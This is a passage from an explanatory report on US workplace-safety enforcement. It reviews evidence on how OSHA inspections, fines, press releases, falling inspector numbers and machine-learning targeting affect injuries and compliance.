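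The real data can't rule this out. Gray and Mendeloff note that penalties and serious violations overlapped in 95 to 99% of cases. To isolate the fine's effect, a researcher would need plants where the inspector found a serious violation but imposed no penalty, and there were almost none.

The plants without penalties are also a poor comparison because some of them only had their records checked. For much of the early 1980s, an inspector on a planned visit first looked at the plant's injury records and, if its injury rate was below the manufacturing average, left without inspecting the plant or issuing a penalty. This rule didn't apply to visits that followed a worker's complaint. In the 1979–85 sample, complaint visits reduced injuries by about 3.3% a year overall and by 4.3% when they led to a penalty. For planned visits, the figures were 1.6% and 4.3%. So the fine appears to matter less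 when the inspector walks round the plant. But the records checks can't explain everything, because visits without penalties still had no detectable effect in Gray and Mendeloff's later samples or in Pennsylvania.

Fixing the cited hazards doesn't seem to explain the whole effect either. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?*, found that inspections with penalties also reduced types of injury unrelated to OSHA's standards. Mendeloff and Gray proposed this test, and the result suggests that some managers did more than the inspector told them to. Gray and Scholz's explanation is that managers can't keep every risk in mind, and an inspection makes them give safety a higher priority. Mendeloff and Gray add that serious findings may surprise managers, and that a visit may remind them of their legal and moral obligations. A fine could strengthen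 any of these effects, but the inspector's list of violations might be enough to produce them.

The federal lottery offers a rough check on the size of the penalty effect. In Gray and Mendeloff's two later samples, about two-thirds of inspections carried a penalty. If penalised visits cut injuries by 19 to 24% everywhere, as in Pennsylvania, and other visits did nothing, the average inspection would cut injuries by 13 to 16%. The lottery estimate was lower, at 9%. That is what one would expect if some of the fall at penalised plants would have happened without an inspection, but it isn't decisive, because the two studies covered different workplaces and the lottery's margin of error is wide.

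### Larger and smaller fines

On 1 August 2016, OSHA's maximum fines rose by 78%. The maximum went from $7,000 to $12,471 for a serious violation and from $70,000 to $124,709 for a wilful or repeated one, according to *OSHA Announces Massive Penalty Increases (and for other Agencies)* (2016), a note to employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips. No study seems to have isolated the effect of this increase on injuries, although it looks like an excellent opportunity to measure what larger fines do. The review by Tompa and colleagues covers only studies published up to June 2013, before the increase, according to Safety+Health's *Government inspections and fines lead to safer workplaces, researchers claim*.

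Becker's formula predicts that the penalty increase would have a small effect at most workplaces. With a 1% yearly chance of inspection, it raised the expected penalty for an unguarded press from $70 to about $125 a year, while the guard still cost the equivalent of $1,295 a year. The increase matters more to an employer who already has a citation, since a repeated violation could now cost up to $124,709.

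The timing of the increase might still allow a good study. The higher amounts applied to inspections as far back as November 2015 if OSHA issued the citation after 1 August 2016. Two shops inspected in the same week of June for the same hazard could have received quite different fines because one citation went out in July and the other in August. Comparing later injuries at such shops would isolate the effect of the larger fine, provided OSHA didn't delay the worst offenders' citations until August.

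Watson's study compares small fines with large ones, but it measured jobs and closures, not injuries. Watson cites earlier work that linked higher fines to greater improvements in safety. But OSHA bases fines mainly on how dangerous the violation is, so small and large fines punish different violations. Watson reports an average fine of $12 per worker for lead violations, which an employer can often fix by laundering contaminated clothes. For methylene chloride, a chemical that requires expensive air filtration, the average was $6,500. If a plant closes or its injuries fall after a large fine, the cause may be the filters rather than the fine.

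The size of the fine may not be what matters most. In Pennsylvania, citations for violating the personal protective equipment standard did the most to prevent injuries. In Watson's national sample, failing to provide such equipment drew an average fine of only $80 per worker, compared with $2,700 for violations involving machine guards and training. This comparison is only suggestive, because the samples differ and fines for missing eye and face protection were much higher, at $1,500.

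In an older study, *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Gray and Scholz found that the size of a fine and its probability had unequal effects on accidents. This is some evidence against treating the two as interchangeable, as Becker's formula does for a firm that is indifferent to risk. Gray and Scholz took it as a reason to prefer a model of how managers behave over one in which firms respond only to the expected penalty.

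A larger fine could even delay the repair, because it gives the employer more reason to contest the citation, and contesting it suspends the duty to fix the hazard.

The US Department of Labor (2025) announced in July that it was making OSHA fines smaller. The 70% reduction for small firms, previously limited to those with 10 or fewer employees, now applies to firms with up to 25. Employers that OSHA or a state agency has never inspected now qualify for a further 20% off, as do those inspected in the past five years without a serious, wilful or failure-to-abate violation. Employers who immediately correct a hazard can get 15% off. Previously, they had to fix it during the inspection or on the same day to get a reduction for quick correction, according to Jenner & Block's *Recent OSHA Activity Provides Additional Mitigation Opportunities to Employers* (2025).

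Our metalworking shop, with its 20 employees and no previous inspection, could qualify for all three. If OSHA applies them one after another, the maximum fine for its press becomes

$16,550 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ $3,376

which is about a fifth of the official maximum. The lack of an inflation adjustment in 2026 makes fines a little smaller again in real terms. States that run their own programmes must keep their penalties at least as effective as the federal ones, but they don't have to go higher. Hawaii has left its maximums at the 2025 level too, as Occupational Health & Safety's *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026* (2026) reports.

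Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the 2025 changes either, but the new rules create a cutoff that could help to measure it. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that firms with 26 to 100 workers get only 30% off for size. On a starting fine of $16,550, a firm with 25 workers would pay $4,965 and a firm with 26 would pay $11,585, before any other reductions. If injuries fall mainly because of the finding, inspected firms on either side of the cutoff should improve by about the same amount, and the discounts will have done little harm to safety at those firms. If the larger fine matters, the firms with 26 workers should improve more.

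### Enforcement and advice

The political scientists Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that strict enforcement can make workplaces less safe than they might be. An inspector who cites every breach, however trivial, teaches managers to do only what the rules require, say as little as possible and fight citations. A more flexible inspector can overlook a minor breach in return for help with a serious hazard, including one that no rule covers. In their view, this cooperation improves safety more than a fine would.

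Washington State's safety agency carries out inspections and also offers voluntary consultations, usually at the request of the business. *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025), the latest in a long series of annual studies, compared compensation claims in the year of a visit with claims in the following year. It covered 17,999 firms, of which 427 had an inspection and 101 a consultation, and adjusted for each firm's size and earlier claims. Results vary widely from year to year, so the study also gives five-year averages. "Fixed sites" are workplaces such as factories and shops, as opposed to those in industries like construction and transport.

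| Average change in claims rate, 2019–2023 | Fixed sites | Other businesses | Fixed sites, excluding musculoskeletal injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visit | −1.2% | −3.1% | +1.0% |
| Inspection without a citation | −15.5% | −4.6% | −10.4% |
| Inspection with a citation | −24.7% | −8.3% | −26.5% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% | −10.7% |

At fixed sites, advice appears to do about as well as enforcement, since inspections as a whole preceded a fall of 21.8%. But firms that ask for a consultation have already decided to pay attention to safety and might have improved anyway, whereas inspectors mostly visit firms that didn't invite them. The comparison also depends on the period. From 1999 to 2008, claims at fixed sites fell by an average of 4.9% after consultations and 11.2% after inspections, but since 2011 both figures have been between 18 and 19%. An earlier study, *The impact of regulatory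 enforcement and consultation visits* (Foley, Fan and colleagues, 2012), pooled the first ten years and concluded only that consultations might have similar results to enforcement. The 13.8% rise after consultations at other businesses is probably mostly noise, because there were only 42 such consultations in the latest year.

The last column of the table, which leaves out musculoskeletal disorders such as strained backs, is more favourable to enforcement. Washington has no specific rule on the hazards that cause these disorders, so an inspector has less to cite. Leaving them out halves the fall after a consultation but hardly changes the fall after inspections as a whole, which is 20.8%. For the injuries that the rules do cover, inspections seem to work about twice as well as consultations.

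Regression to the mean probably exaggerates all these falls, since a serious injury can lead to both a claim and an inspection. In the latest year, about two-thirds of inspections were unplanned, including visits after complaints and hospital admissions. Over five years, claims at fixed sites fell just as much after planned inspections, which is somewhat reassuring, but a firm's claims history also helps determine whether it gets a planned visit. A fall of over 20% is more than double the lottery estimate. The sample is also narrow, because the method can evaluate only about 15% of visits, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Effectiveness of Compliance Activities*.

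The Washington figures suggest that a visit may reduce claims even without a penalty. At fixed sites, claims fell by 15.5% after inspections that found nothing to cite, compared with 1.2% at firms with no visit. The fall was about nine percentage points larger after inspections that led to a citation, which could be due to the citation itself or to the hazards that prompted it.

The data also partly address Bardach and Kagan's argument. If citations mostly produced resentment and minimal compliance, inspections with citations should do no better than inspections without them, and penalties shouldn't reduce injuries that the standards don't cover. But in Washington, claims fell more where inspectors issued citations, and in Pennsylvania, penalties reduced injuries whether or not the standards covered them. Any loss of goodwill toward the inspectors was therefore too small to cancel the benefit.

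However, none of these studies measured managers' frankness with inspectors, which is a large part of what Bardach and Kagan feared losing. An inspector can see an unguarded press without the owner's help. Losing frankness would matter more where the danger is hard to see and the inspector must rely on the firm to explain it.

The Washington figures also don't show what advice would achieve by itself. Firms that ask for a consultation there know that the same agency can send an inspector with the power to fine them, and some may be asking for that reason. The Labor Department's trial of the federal programme did include a group that received only a warning letter, but it was too small to detect any plausible difference.

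## How enforcement affects firms that were not inspected

Reviews have found mixed evidence that the chance of being inspected reduces injuries. Tompa and colleagues found stronger evidence for inspections with penalties. Publicity may have a much larger effect than the chance of inspection. When OSHA issued press releases about employers it had fined heavily, inspectors later found about 30% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 50 km. That estimate comes from a single policy, though, and OSHA now issues far fewer of these releases.

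### Why a small chance of inspection may not deter

Managers can only respond to what they believe the chance of a penalty is, and they have little evidence for estimating it. Suppose the owner of our metalworking shop knows 50 other owners, each with a 1% chance of inspection a year. The owner would hear of one inspection every two years on average. If OSHA doubled its inspections, the owner would hear of one a year, and might take a decade to notice the difference.

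Johnson suggests that many managers know little about OSHA's enforcement because it reaches so few workplaces. He cites a survey of 233 manufacturers, in which firms that could recall more enforcement actions against other firms were more likely to have improved their own environmental performance. This fits the idea that firms respond to cases they hear about, but firms that already care about pollution may remember such cases better.

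The threat of inspection is also hard to study, because similar workplaces all face much the same threat. The mixed results may therefore reflect the limits of the studies as much as the actual effect of the threat.

### The press-release policy

Until 2009, each of OSHA's ten regional offices decided when to publicise a case. The New England and Southeast offices issued press releases for fines of $40,000 or more, the office covering part of the Midwest used a cutoff of $100,000, and some offices issued almost no releases. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters set the cutoff at $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. David Michaels, who ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017, called the policy "regulation by shaming". Only about 1% of inspections led to fines large enough to meet the cutoff.

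A typical OSHA press release named the employer, listed the violations and fines, and implied that the employer had endangered its workers. In April 2009, for example, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and announced that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

Johnson compared what happened near workplaces fined just above the cutoff with what happened near those fined just below it. Inspectors vary in how strict they are and don't check every standard on every visit, so whether a fine comes to $39,000 or $41,000 is largely luck. Employers couldn't aim to stay below the cutoff because OSHA never announced it. Fines didn't bunch on either side of the cutoff, which suggests that inspectors weren't pushing them over it. Workplaces just above and just below it also had similar inspection histories and were about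 equally likely to have a union.

OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so the employers most likely to see one were nearby and in the same business. Johnson's main definition of a peer is a workplace within 5 km and in the same sector. All of manufacturing is one sector, so a metalworking shop could count as a peer of the poultry plant. He then counted the violations that inspectors found at peers over the next three years.

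### How much the neighbours improved

Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at peers of workplaces just above the cutoff. OSHA's offices followed the rule loosely, however, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. As in Li and Singleton's study, the effect of the release is the first number divided by the second:

0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

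This is a 73% fall from the average of 2.3 violations among peers of workplaces below the cutoff. The online appendix to Johnson's published article shows a smaller effect over wider areas. The intervals below are approximate, calculated from the standard errors.

| Peers within | Average violations below the cutoff | Fewer violations after a release | 95% confidence interval | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
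| 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 0.4 to 2.9 | 73% |
| 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | 0.0 to 1.6 | 37% |
| 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 37% |
| 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 30% |

Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at any distance. For those in the same sector, the improvement was still visible in the third year.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, doubted the result, telling the magazine Safety+Health that too many other things affect safety. Johnson's checks address much of this objection. Before 2009, only the New England and Southeast offices used the $40,000 cutoff for press releases. In those regions, peers of workplaces fined just over $40,000 had fewer violations than peers of those fined just under it. The other regions showed no such difference, so the slightly larger fine is unlikely to have caused it. Johnson also found no drop in violations at cutoffs he had made up.

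The comparison could also be biased because the study counts violations only at inspected workplaces. If a press release changes which workplaces get inspected, for instance by prompting workers to complain, the inspected peers on the two sides of the cutoff may not be comparable. Planned inspections mostly avoid this problem, because OSHA schedules them for reasons unrelated to events at the workplace. At planned inspections, peers' fines were about 43% lower after a release, compared with 45% at all inspections, although the planned-inspection result falls just short of statistical significance.

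The 73% is probably too high. Its confidence interval runs from about 20% to well over 100%, and a fall of more than 100% is impossible. The figures for the worst violations, those that were wilful or repeated, look even stranger. Inspectors found 0.05 fewer of them per inspection above the cutoff. Dividing by 0.24 implies that each press release prevented about 0.2 per inspection, which is more than the average of 0.12 among peers below the cutoff. The simpler explanation is that chance inflated the estimate, although the extra releases may have happened to go out in places with unusually bad employers. The 30% for the 50 km circle is safer to use because it draws on 40 times as many inspections.

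The evidence on injuries has the same weakness. In the 2017 draft of his paper, Johnson counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. Groups of peers just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer such inspections over three years, 47% below an average of about 0.28. Only about a quarter of those groups had a press release because of the cutoff, so to account for that difference, each release would have to prevent about 0.5 accidents in a group that could expect only 0.28. Press releases may well reduce serious accidents, but these accidents are too rare for the study to show by how much.

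### Where the 210 inspections come from

The abstract of the published article contains the study's best-known claim, that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Johnson explained the calculation to Safety+Health. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspects about 311 other workplaces in the same sector within 50 km, and finds 30% fewer violations at them. An ordinary inspection reduces violations at the same workplace's next inspection by 48%, according to the study by Ko and colleagues. The release is therefore worth

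311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 194 inspections

and the published 210 presumably comes from the same sum with unrounded inputs.

This number is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the fall within the 50 km circle gives a range of about 50 to 340 inspections. The number also depends on the 48%, which comes from one of the weaker studies of inspections. The 2017 draft gave a range of 28 to 48% for the same effect, and using 28% would raise the number to about 330. That draft estimated that a release was worth "at least 40" inspections, because it counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 km and assumed that each of those workplaces improved at least twice as much as it would have after its own inspection.

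Johnson estimates that one press release reduces violations as much as 210 inspections. He leaves out improvements at peers that OSHA never inspected, which makes 210 too low, but he also leaves out any effect that an ordinary inspection has on neighbouring firms, which makes it too high. Because the estimate is based on violations, a release may not prevent as many injuries as 210 inspections would.

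Press releases can't replace OSHA's inspections, because each release requires an inspection that ends in a large fine, and only about 1 in 100 inspections leads to a release. This suggests that publicity adds a lot to the effect of inspections OSHA has already paid for.

### Why employers respond

Johnson's explanation is that employers fear how their own workers will react to publicity about hazards. Workers who read that a nearby factory is dangerous might ask for machine guards, demand higher pay for the risk, or quit. This gives employers a reason to fix hazards before OSHA publicises them.

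Press releases had more effect where workers had more bargaining power, as we would expect if that explanation is right. Within 10 km, a release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection in counties where unions were relatively common and had no effect where they were rare. Releases had no detectable effect in "right-to-work" states, where workers in a unionised workplace can decline to pay union fees, but led to 1.69 fewer violations in other states. According to the 2017 draft, workplaces in strongly unionised areas improved whether or not they had a union themselves.

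This is decent evidence, but counties with strong unions also differ from other counties in their industries, politics and local press. Any of these could affect how employers react to bad news.

Newspaper coverage also seems to strengthen the effect of OSHA press releases. A small local paper is more likely than a large one to cover a release. Between 5 and 50 km away, releases led to 1.29 fewer violations where the main newspaper served few postal areas and 0.42 fewer where it served many. When Johnson measured newspaper size by circulation instead, the gap was similar but could easily be due to chance.

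Another explanation is that managers might learn from press releases that inspections are more likely than they had thought, or that OSHA is cracking down on a particular hazard. Johnson argues against the second idea because peers had 0.22 fewer violations both of the standards mentioned in the release and of other standards. In proportion, though, violations of the mentioned standards fell more, by 25% compared with 15%, because they were less common to begin with. That difference is small compared with the margin of error, so the test is weak evidence either way.

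Johnson's evidence against the first idea comes from the publicised workplaces themselves. They had already been inspected and fined, so they hardly needed a press release to learn that OSHA inspects and fines people. Yet workplaces just above the cutoff had 1.4 fewer violations at later inspections than those just below it, which averaged 2.5. This estimate uses only 468 inspections, and it is implausibly large given how little the cutoff changed the chance of a release. It shrinks to 0.64 and is no longer significant when inspections that followed complaints, referrals and accidents are excluded. Johnson calls these results suggestive. They are some evidence that publicity improves safety at the firm it names, but the evidence that it improves safety at neighbouring firms is much better.

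Press releases may also lead workers to complain to OSHA. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023, using the same cutoffs. In the six months after a release, workers in the same industry and county sent OSHA about 15% more complaints. The increase occurred only when a news outlet covered the release. It was found mainly in states with high union membership, in places far from an OSHA office, and after releases that included instructions for filing a complaint.

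These findings make the two explanations hard to separate. An employer who worries that a worker will phone OSHA fears both the worker and the fine, and in Becker's formula the worker's call raises p, the probability of punishment. Still, the calls themselves can't explain much of what Johnson found. Heese and Leonelli estimate that the 554 releases together led to about 400 extra complaints and 172 extra inspections, or about one inspection for every three releases. The extra complaints also stopped after about six months, while the peer facilities in Johnson's study stayed safer for three years. Heese and Leonelli estimate that the releases prevented 144 injuries in the longer term, about one for every four releases, which is a much smaller benefit than Johnson's figure of 210 inspections per release suggests.

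The risk of losing customers may also influence firms. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that a flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release. It also repeats a former OSHA director's account that company lawyers said their clients feared a press release more than a fine. This account is plausible, but it is second-hand and comes from someone who ran the agency.

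### Fines for water pollution

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, found a similarly large effect on other firms but explained it differently. They estimated that one additional fine for water pollution cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. In a state with 20 such plants, a researcher who looked only at the fined plant would therefore miss roughly 95% of the benefit.

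Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. A fine shows every plant in the state that the regulator is willing to punish violations, so each plant thinks it is more likely to be fined. According to Johnson's summary of their study, inspections that didn't end in a fine had no detectable effect on the statewide rate. An inspection alone apparently did little to convince other plants that they might be fined.

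The two studies may give different reasons for the effect because they cover different industries. Plants with permits to discharge into American waters generally have to report their own discharges, so the regulator often knows about a violation already, and plants are unsure only whether it will act. When it fines one plant, the others learn that it will. OSHA usually doesn't know about an unguarded press until someone visits or complains, so other shops learn little from one shop's fine about their own chance of being caught. It makes sense that workers and newspapers would matter more there.

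Neither study used random assignment, and the pollution estimate also lacks a cutoff like Johnson's. Regulators may fine more plants when they are also getting tougher in other ways, which would make fines look more effective than they are.

### What became of the policy

Johnson studied press releases from late 2009 to 2012, when the policy was new to most of the country and employers hadn't been told about it, so a release could surprise them. Once employers expect publicity, another release may have less effect, because the threat of it may already have changed their behavior.

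The policy of publicizing enforcement also depended on who ran the government. *Cone of Silence on enforcement news from U.S. Labor Department* (Feldman, 2017) reports that OSHA issued 33 enforcement releases in November 2016 and more than 50 between then and the change of administration in January 2017. OSHA then issued none for at least seven weeks. When releases resumed, they were about workshops and partnerships with industry, according to ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*. An employers' lawyer told ENR that every earlier enforcement release had been "intended to embarrass".

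By February 2020, OSHA was naming cited employers again. That September, the Labor Department told its agencies to wait for a court judgment or a settlement instead of announcing initial citations, except in extraordinary circumstances, according to the labour law blog OnLabor (2020). Bloomberg Law's *OSHA Information Throttle Threatens Worker Safety, Advocates Say* (2020) reports that OSHA also stopped publishing the detailed citations with its announcements, so anyone who wanted one had to file a freedom of information request.

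Employers had complained that the press releases treated accusations as final and that the department didn't issue corrections when it withdrew a citation, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2020). The objection is fair, since many employers negotiate their fines down after the announcement. But waiting until a case ends could remove much of the deterrent effect, because a contested case can take years and a local newspaper may not report it by then.

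That restriction no longer holds in practice. OSHA's *News Releases* page lists announcements of new citations throughout 2025 and 2026, often with the employer's name or the proposed fine in the headline. But OSHA now issues far fewer than it once did. The page lists about 32 in the twelve months to July 2026, roughly as many as OSHA's enforcement releases in November 2016 alone. Many followed a death or a serious injury, and it is unclear whether OSHA still applies any fixed cutoff.

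OSHA also has fewer large fines to announce. It imposed $94 million in penalties in the first nine months of the second Trump administration, 47% less than in comparable periods over the previous 17 years, according to the research group Good Jobs First (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Even a full return to the 2009 policy might achieve less than it did then, because the effect was strongest where local newspapers and unions were strong, and both have declined. In a 2020 interview with the American Economic Association, Johnson suggested that social media might partly replace newspapers in this role, since workers at companies such as Starbucks and Google already used it to publicise their employers' bad practices. He left that question for future research.

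## The number of inspectors and the choice of where to send them

OSHA and its state partners visit fewer than 1% of American workplaces in a year, and federal OSHA lost more than a fifth of its inspectors in the year to September 2025. Agencies can prevent more injuries by hiring more inspectors or by choosing better places to send them. Simulations based on the federal lottery suggest that better choices could have prevented up to twice as many serious injuries with the same number of visits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator doubled its inspections of some polluting factories but assigned the extra visits at random, and compliance barely improved.

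### How many inspectors OSHA has

The Labor Department's Inspector General, who audits OSHA, counted 846 federal inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). OSHA's own figures are 812 at the end of fiscal 2024 and 629 a year later. The two sets of figures differ at least partly because they come from different dates. In date order, the four figures show the number of inspectors falling at an increasing rate.

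| Date | Federal inspectors | Counted by | Average loss per month since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 846 | Inspector General | |
| September 2024 | 812 | OSHA | 5 |
| June 2025 | 736 | Inspector General | 8 |
| September 2025 | 629 | OSHA | 36 |

The last drop is so steep that the two offices may also be counting different staff, such as trainees or people who had already agreed to leave.

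Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) attributes the loss of inspectors to attrition and a hiring freeze. David Keeling, who runs OSHA, said in the article that he wanted to start filling 180 vacancies, although the freeze was still in force. Esola's *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says* (2026) reported that OSHA expected inspector numbers to rise that year, but it is unclear whether they have. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Inspector General still listed limited inspection resources among the department's main challenges.

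Funding may also fall. Poydock (2026), in *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies*, reports that in June a House committee approved a 2027 budget that would cut a combined $71.9 million from OSHA and the division that enforces wage laws. The Senate may not agree to it.

### Fewer inspections

OSHA carried out 29,229 inspections between April and September 2024 and 23,531 in the same months of 2025, a drop of 19.5%. Haynes Boone's *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement*, a law firm's note to employers, takes these numbers from a letter by Senator Elizabeth Warren and five other Democrats. Warren's office received the data confidentially, according to Bloomberg Law's *Warren Probes Work Safety Agency Over Enforcement Decline* (2026). The number of inspectors fell by a similar share, 22.5%, over fiscal 2025, so the inspectors who stayed don't seem to have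 made up for those who left.

The senators' total of 29,229 inspections in six months seems far too high, since OSHA carried out roughly 34,000 in all of fiscal 2024 (17,170 planned and about as many unplanned). The senators' totals may include some state inspections, or count something other than completed visits. The percentage fall is easier to believe, provided OSHA counted the same way both times.

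Citations for wilful violations fell by 42%, about twice as much as inspections did, so there were 28% fewer wilful citations per inspection. Experienced inspectors may have left, or the remaining ones may have had less time to prove that an employer knowingly broke the law. OSHA's leaders may also have wanted fewer such cases. The figures don't separate these explanations.

Nobody seems to have measured what the decline did to injuries. The 5,070 deaths at work that Poydock cites happened in 2024, before most of the inspectors left. National statistics would probably not show the effect anyway. If each of the 5,698 missing inspections would have prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, as in the federal trial, the loss is

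5,698 × 2.4 ≈ 13,700 serious injuries

or about 2,700 a year. This is almost certainly too high, because the trial covered only dangerous workplaces with at least 40 employees. American employers record hundreds of thousands of serious injuries a year, so even 2,700 more would be hard to tell from an ordinary fluctuation.

Cuts could also make employers less careful because they no longer expect a visit. Johnson and colleagues looked for such an effect in the federal programme. Workplaces just above the cutoff for OSHA's primary list were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. But among workplaces that OSHA hadn't selected for a visit, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries than those below. In the most precise of three such comparisons, those above had 2% more injuries, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% fewer to 8% more.

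This is only mildly reassuring about the cuts. OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on its list, and the cutoffs usually changed from year to year, so many managers probably didn't know their risk of inspection had gone up. They are more likely to hear that OSHA has lost a fifth of its inspectors.

### The average interval between visits

Conversable Economist puts the number of workplaces under OSHA's jurisdiction at about 8 million. At the 2015 rate of roughly 79,000 federal and state inspections a year, the average interval between visits to a workplace is

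8,000,000 ÷ 79,000 ≈ 101 years

Estimates of how long OSHA would take to inspect every worksite once vary widely. The Inspector General's count of 11.6 million worksites implies 147 years. Finkel (2013), a former director of health standards at OSHA, assumed 100,000 visits a year and 8 million sites in *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, which gives 80 years. The AFL-CIO's latest estimate is longer, at 191 years, probably because it counts only federal inspectors. Finkel also quotes older AFL-CIO figures that range from 26 to 243 years depending on the state.

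With a 1% chance of inspection each year, our metalworking shop has a 90% chance of going the next ten years without one (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). But 1% is an average, and the chance of inspection varies between workplaces. A foundry with a terrible injury record may be inspected every few years, while a condition Congress attaches to OSHA's annual budget forbids most inspections of small employers in low-risk industries.

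OSHA may have broken that condition. In September 2026 the Inspector General warned that the agency might have made nearly 500 barred inspections over 14 months. OSHA looked at 27 of the case files and found that four inspections met none of the permitted exceptions. It blamed coding errors for the other 23. If that is right, OSHA mostly sent inspectors to places it was allowed to visit but kept poor records, which would make those records less useful for choosing future visits.

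### Where a visit prevents the most injuries

The federal programme chose workplaces by their injury rates two years earlier, so some of those chosen had just had an unusually bad year. Injury rates also don't account for the size of a workplace. A plant with 40 workers and 15 injuries per 100 workers has 6 injuries a year, while a plant with 1,000 workers and a rate of 8 has 80. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at either plant, that is about half an injury a year at the first and seven at the second.

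Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to rank workplaces in two other ways. One model predicts how many serious injuries a workplace will have over five years if OSHA doesn't choose it for inspection. The other predicts how many of those injuries an inspection would prevent:

injuries averted = injuries without an inspection − injuries with one

The two rankings can disagree, as in this invented example.

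| Workplace | Injuries without an inspection | Injuries with an inspection | Injuries averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Warehouse | 18 | 14 | 4 |

An agency that sends inspectors where injuries are most common might choose a foundry over a warehouse, even if inspecting the warehouse would prevent more injuries. This could happen if the foundry's manager ignores inspectors, or if most of the injuries there are strained backs, which few rules cover.

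Both models use about 30 facts about each workplace, including its injuries over the previous four years, its size and industry, earlier inspections and complaints, and how promptly it pays its bills. The first model was trained on workplaces that OSHA's lottery did not select, because their later injuries show what happens when OSHA doesn't select a workplace.

The second model is harder to build, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. It uses a causal forest, which sorts workplaces into groups with similar characteristics and compares those chosen with the others in each group. This comparison is valid because the lottery chose the workplaces. A model can also fit chance patterns in its data, so the researchers trained it on a random half of the workplaces and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 250 different splits.

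Johnson and colleagues conclude that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would avert the most, and nearly as many by inspecting those where it expected the most injuries. Either approach would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same researchers estimate the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers, which matches the $850 million given the value they assign to a serious injury.

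In practice, an inspectorate seems better off predicting injuries than predicting the effect of each inspection. It gives up little of the benefit, and it can check its predictions by waiting to see what happens at workplaces it didn't visit. In the half of the data that the model hadn't seen, the model's injury predictions explained 68% of the variation in injuries, and they did equally well at workplaces outside the lottery. There is no comparable check for the predicted effect of an inspection at a single workplace.

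The researchers also tested both rankings on the 2007–2010 lists alone. Among the workplaces with the most predicted injuries, those that OSHA chose had 0.8 to 1.0 fewer serious injuries a year than those it didn't. Among the workplaces with the largest predicted benefit, the difference was 0.6 to 0.7. The margins of error are wide, so this doesn't prove that ranking by predicted injuries is better, but it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated ranking by predicted benefit. The lower and upper figures come from models trained on different years. One was trained only on data from 2001 to 2006, so the gain can't come entirely from using later data.

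If the model ranks workplaces by averted injuries, it would also send fewer inspectors to workplaces where managers ignore them, because visits there would appear to prevent few injuries. If Harrington was right that firms comply because a bad record brings closer attention, this would reward managers for ignoring inspectors. The researchers mention fairness and transparency as concerns, since it can be hard to tell why a machine-learning model picked one employer over another.

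The doubling also comes from a simulation and is the upper end of its estimates. Large plants take longer to inspect, so if the list is full of them, the same number of visits might require more inspectors.

Better predictions also need better data. Keeling told Bloomberg Law that OSHA doesn't do enough with predictive analytics. But the Inspector General's audit found that between 2016 and 2020, an average of 59% of establishments failed to send OSHA their required yearly injury reports. OSHA couldn't tell whether a particular establishment had to report, so it couldn't send reminders or effectively issue citations.

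Other agencies may know things that OSHA doesn't. Finkel and his colleagues matched OSHA's inspections in 2008 and 2009 with records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). OSHA's penalties were on average more than five times as high at sites that broke pollution rules most or all of the time as at sites the EPA had never inspected. Some of that gap may exist because the EPA inspects heavier industry. But among sites the EPA had inspected, OSHA's penalties also rose with the amount of time a site had spent breaking pollution rules, which suggests that firms that are careless about pollution are often careless about worker safety too.

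### Why some inspections should stay random

A ranking built on reported injuries will rarely pick a firm that hides all its injuries, because that firm looks like one of the safest in the country. Finkel calls such firms wolves that the system fails to find. OSHA partly dealt with this in the federal programme by adding some workplaces to its list each year because they hadn't answered its survey or had reported very low injury rates. Random visits deal with the problem more fully, because the injuries a firm reports don't affect its chance of being picked.

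Johnson and colleagues found no sign that employers were adjusting their reports to stay just below OSHA's cutoffs. That is encouraging, but employers would have struggled to predict the cutoffs, and the test can't detect a firm that reports almost nothing.

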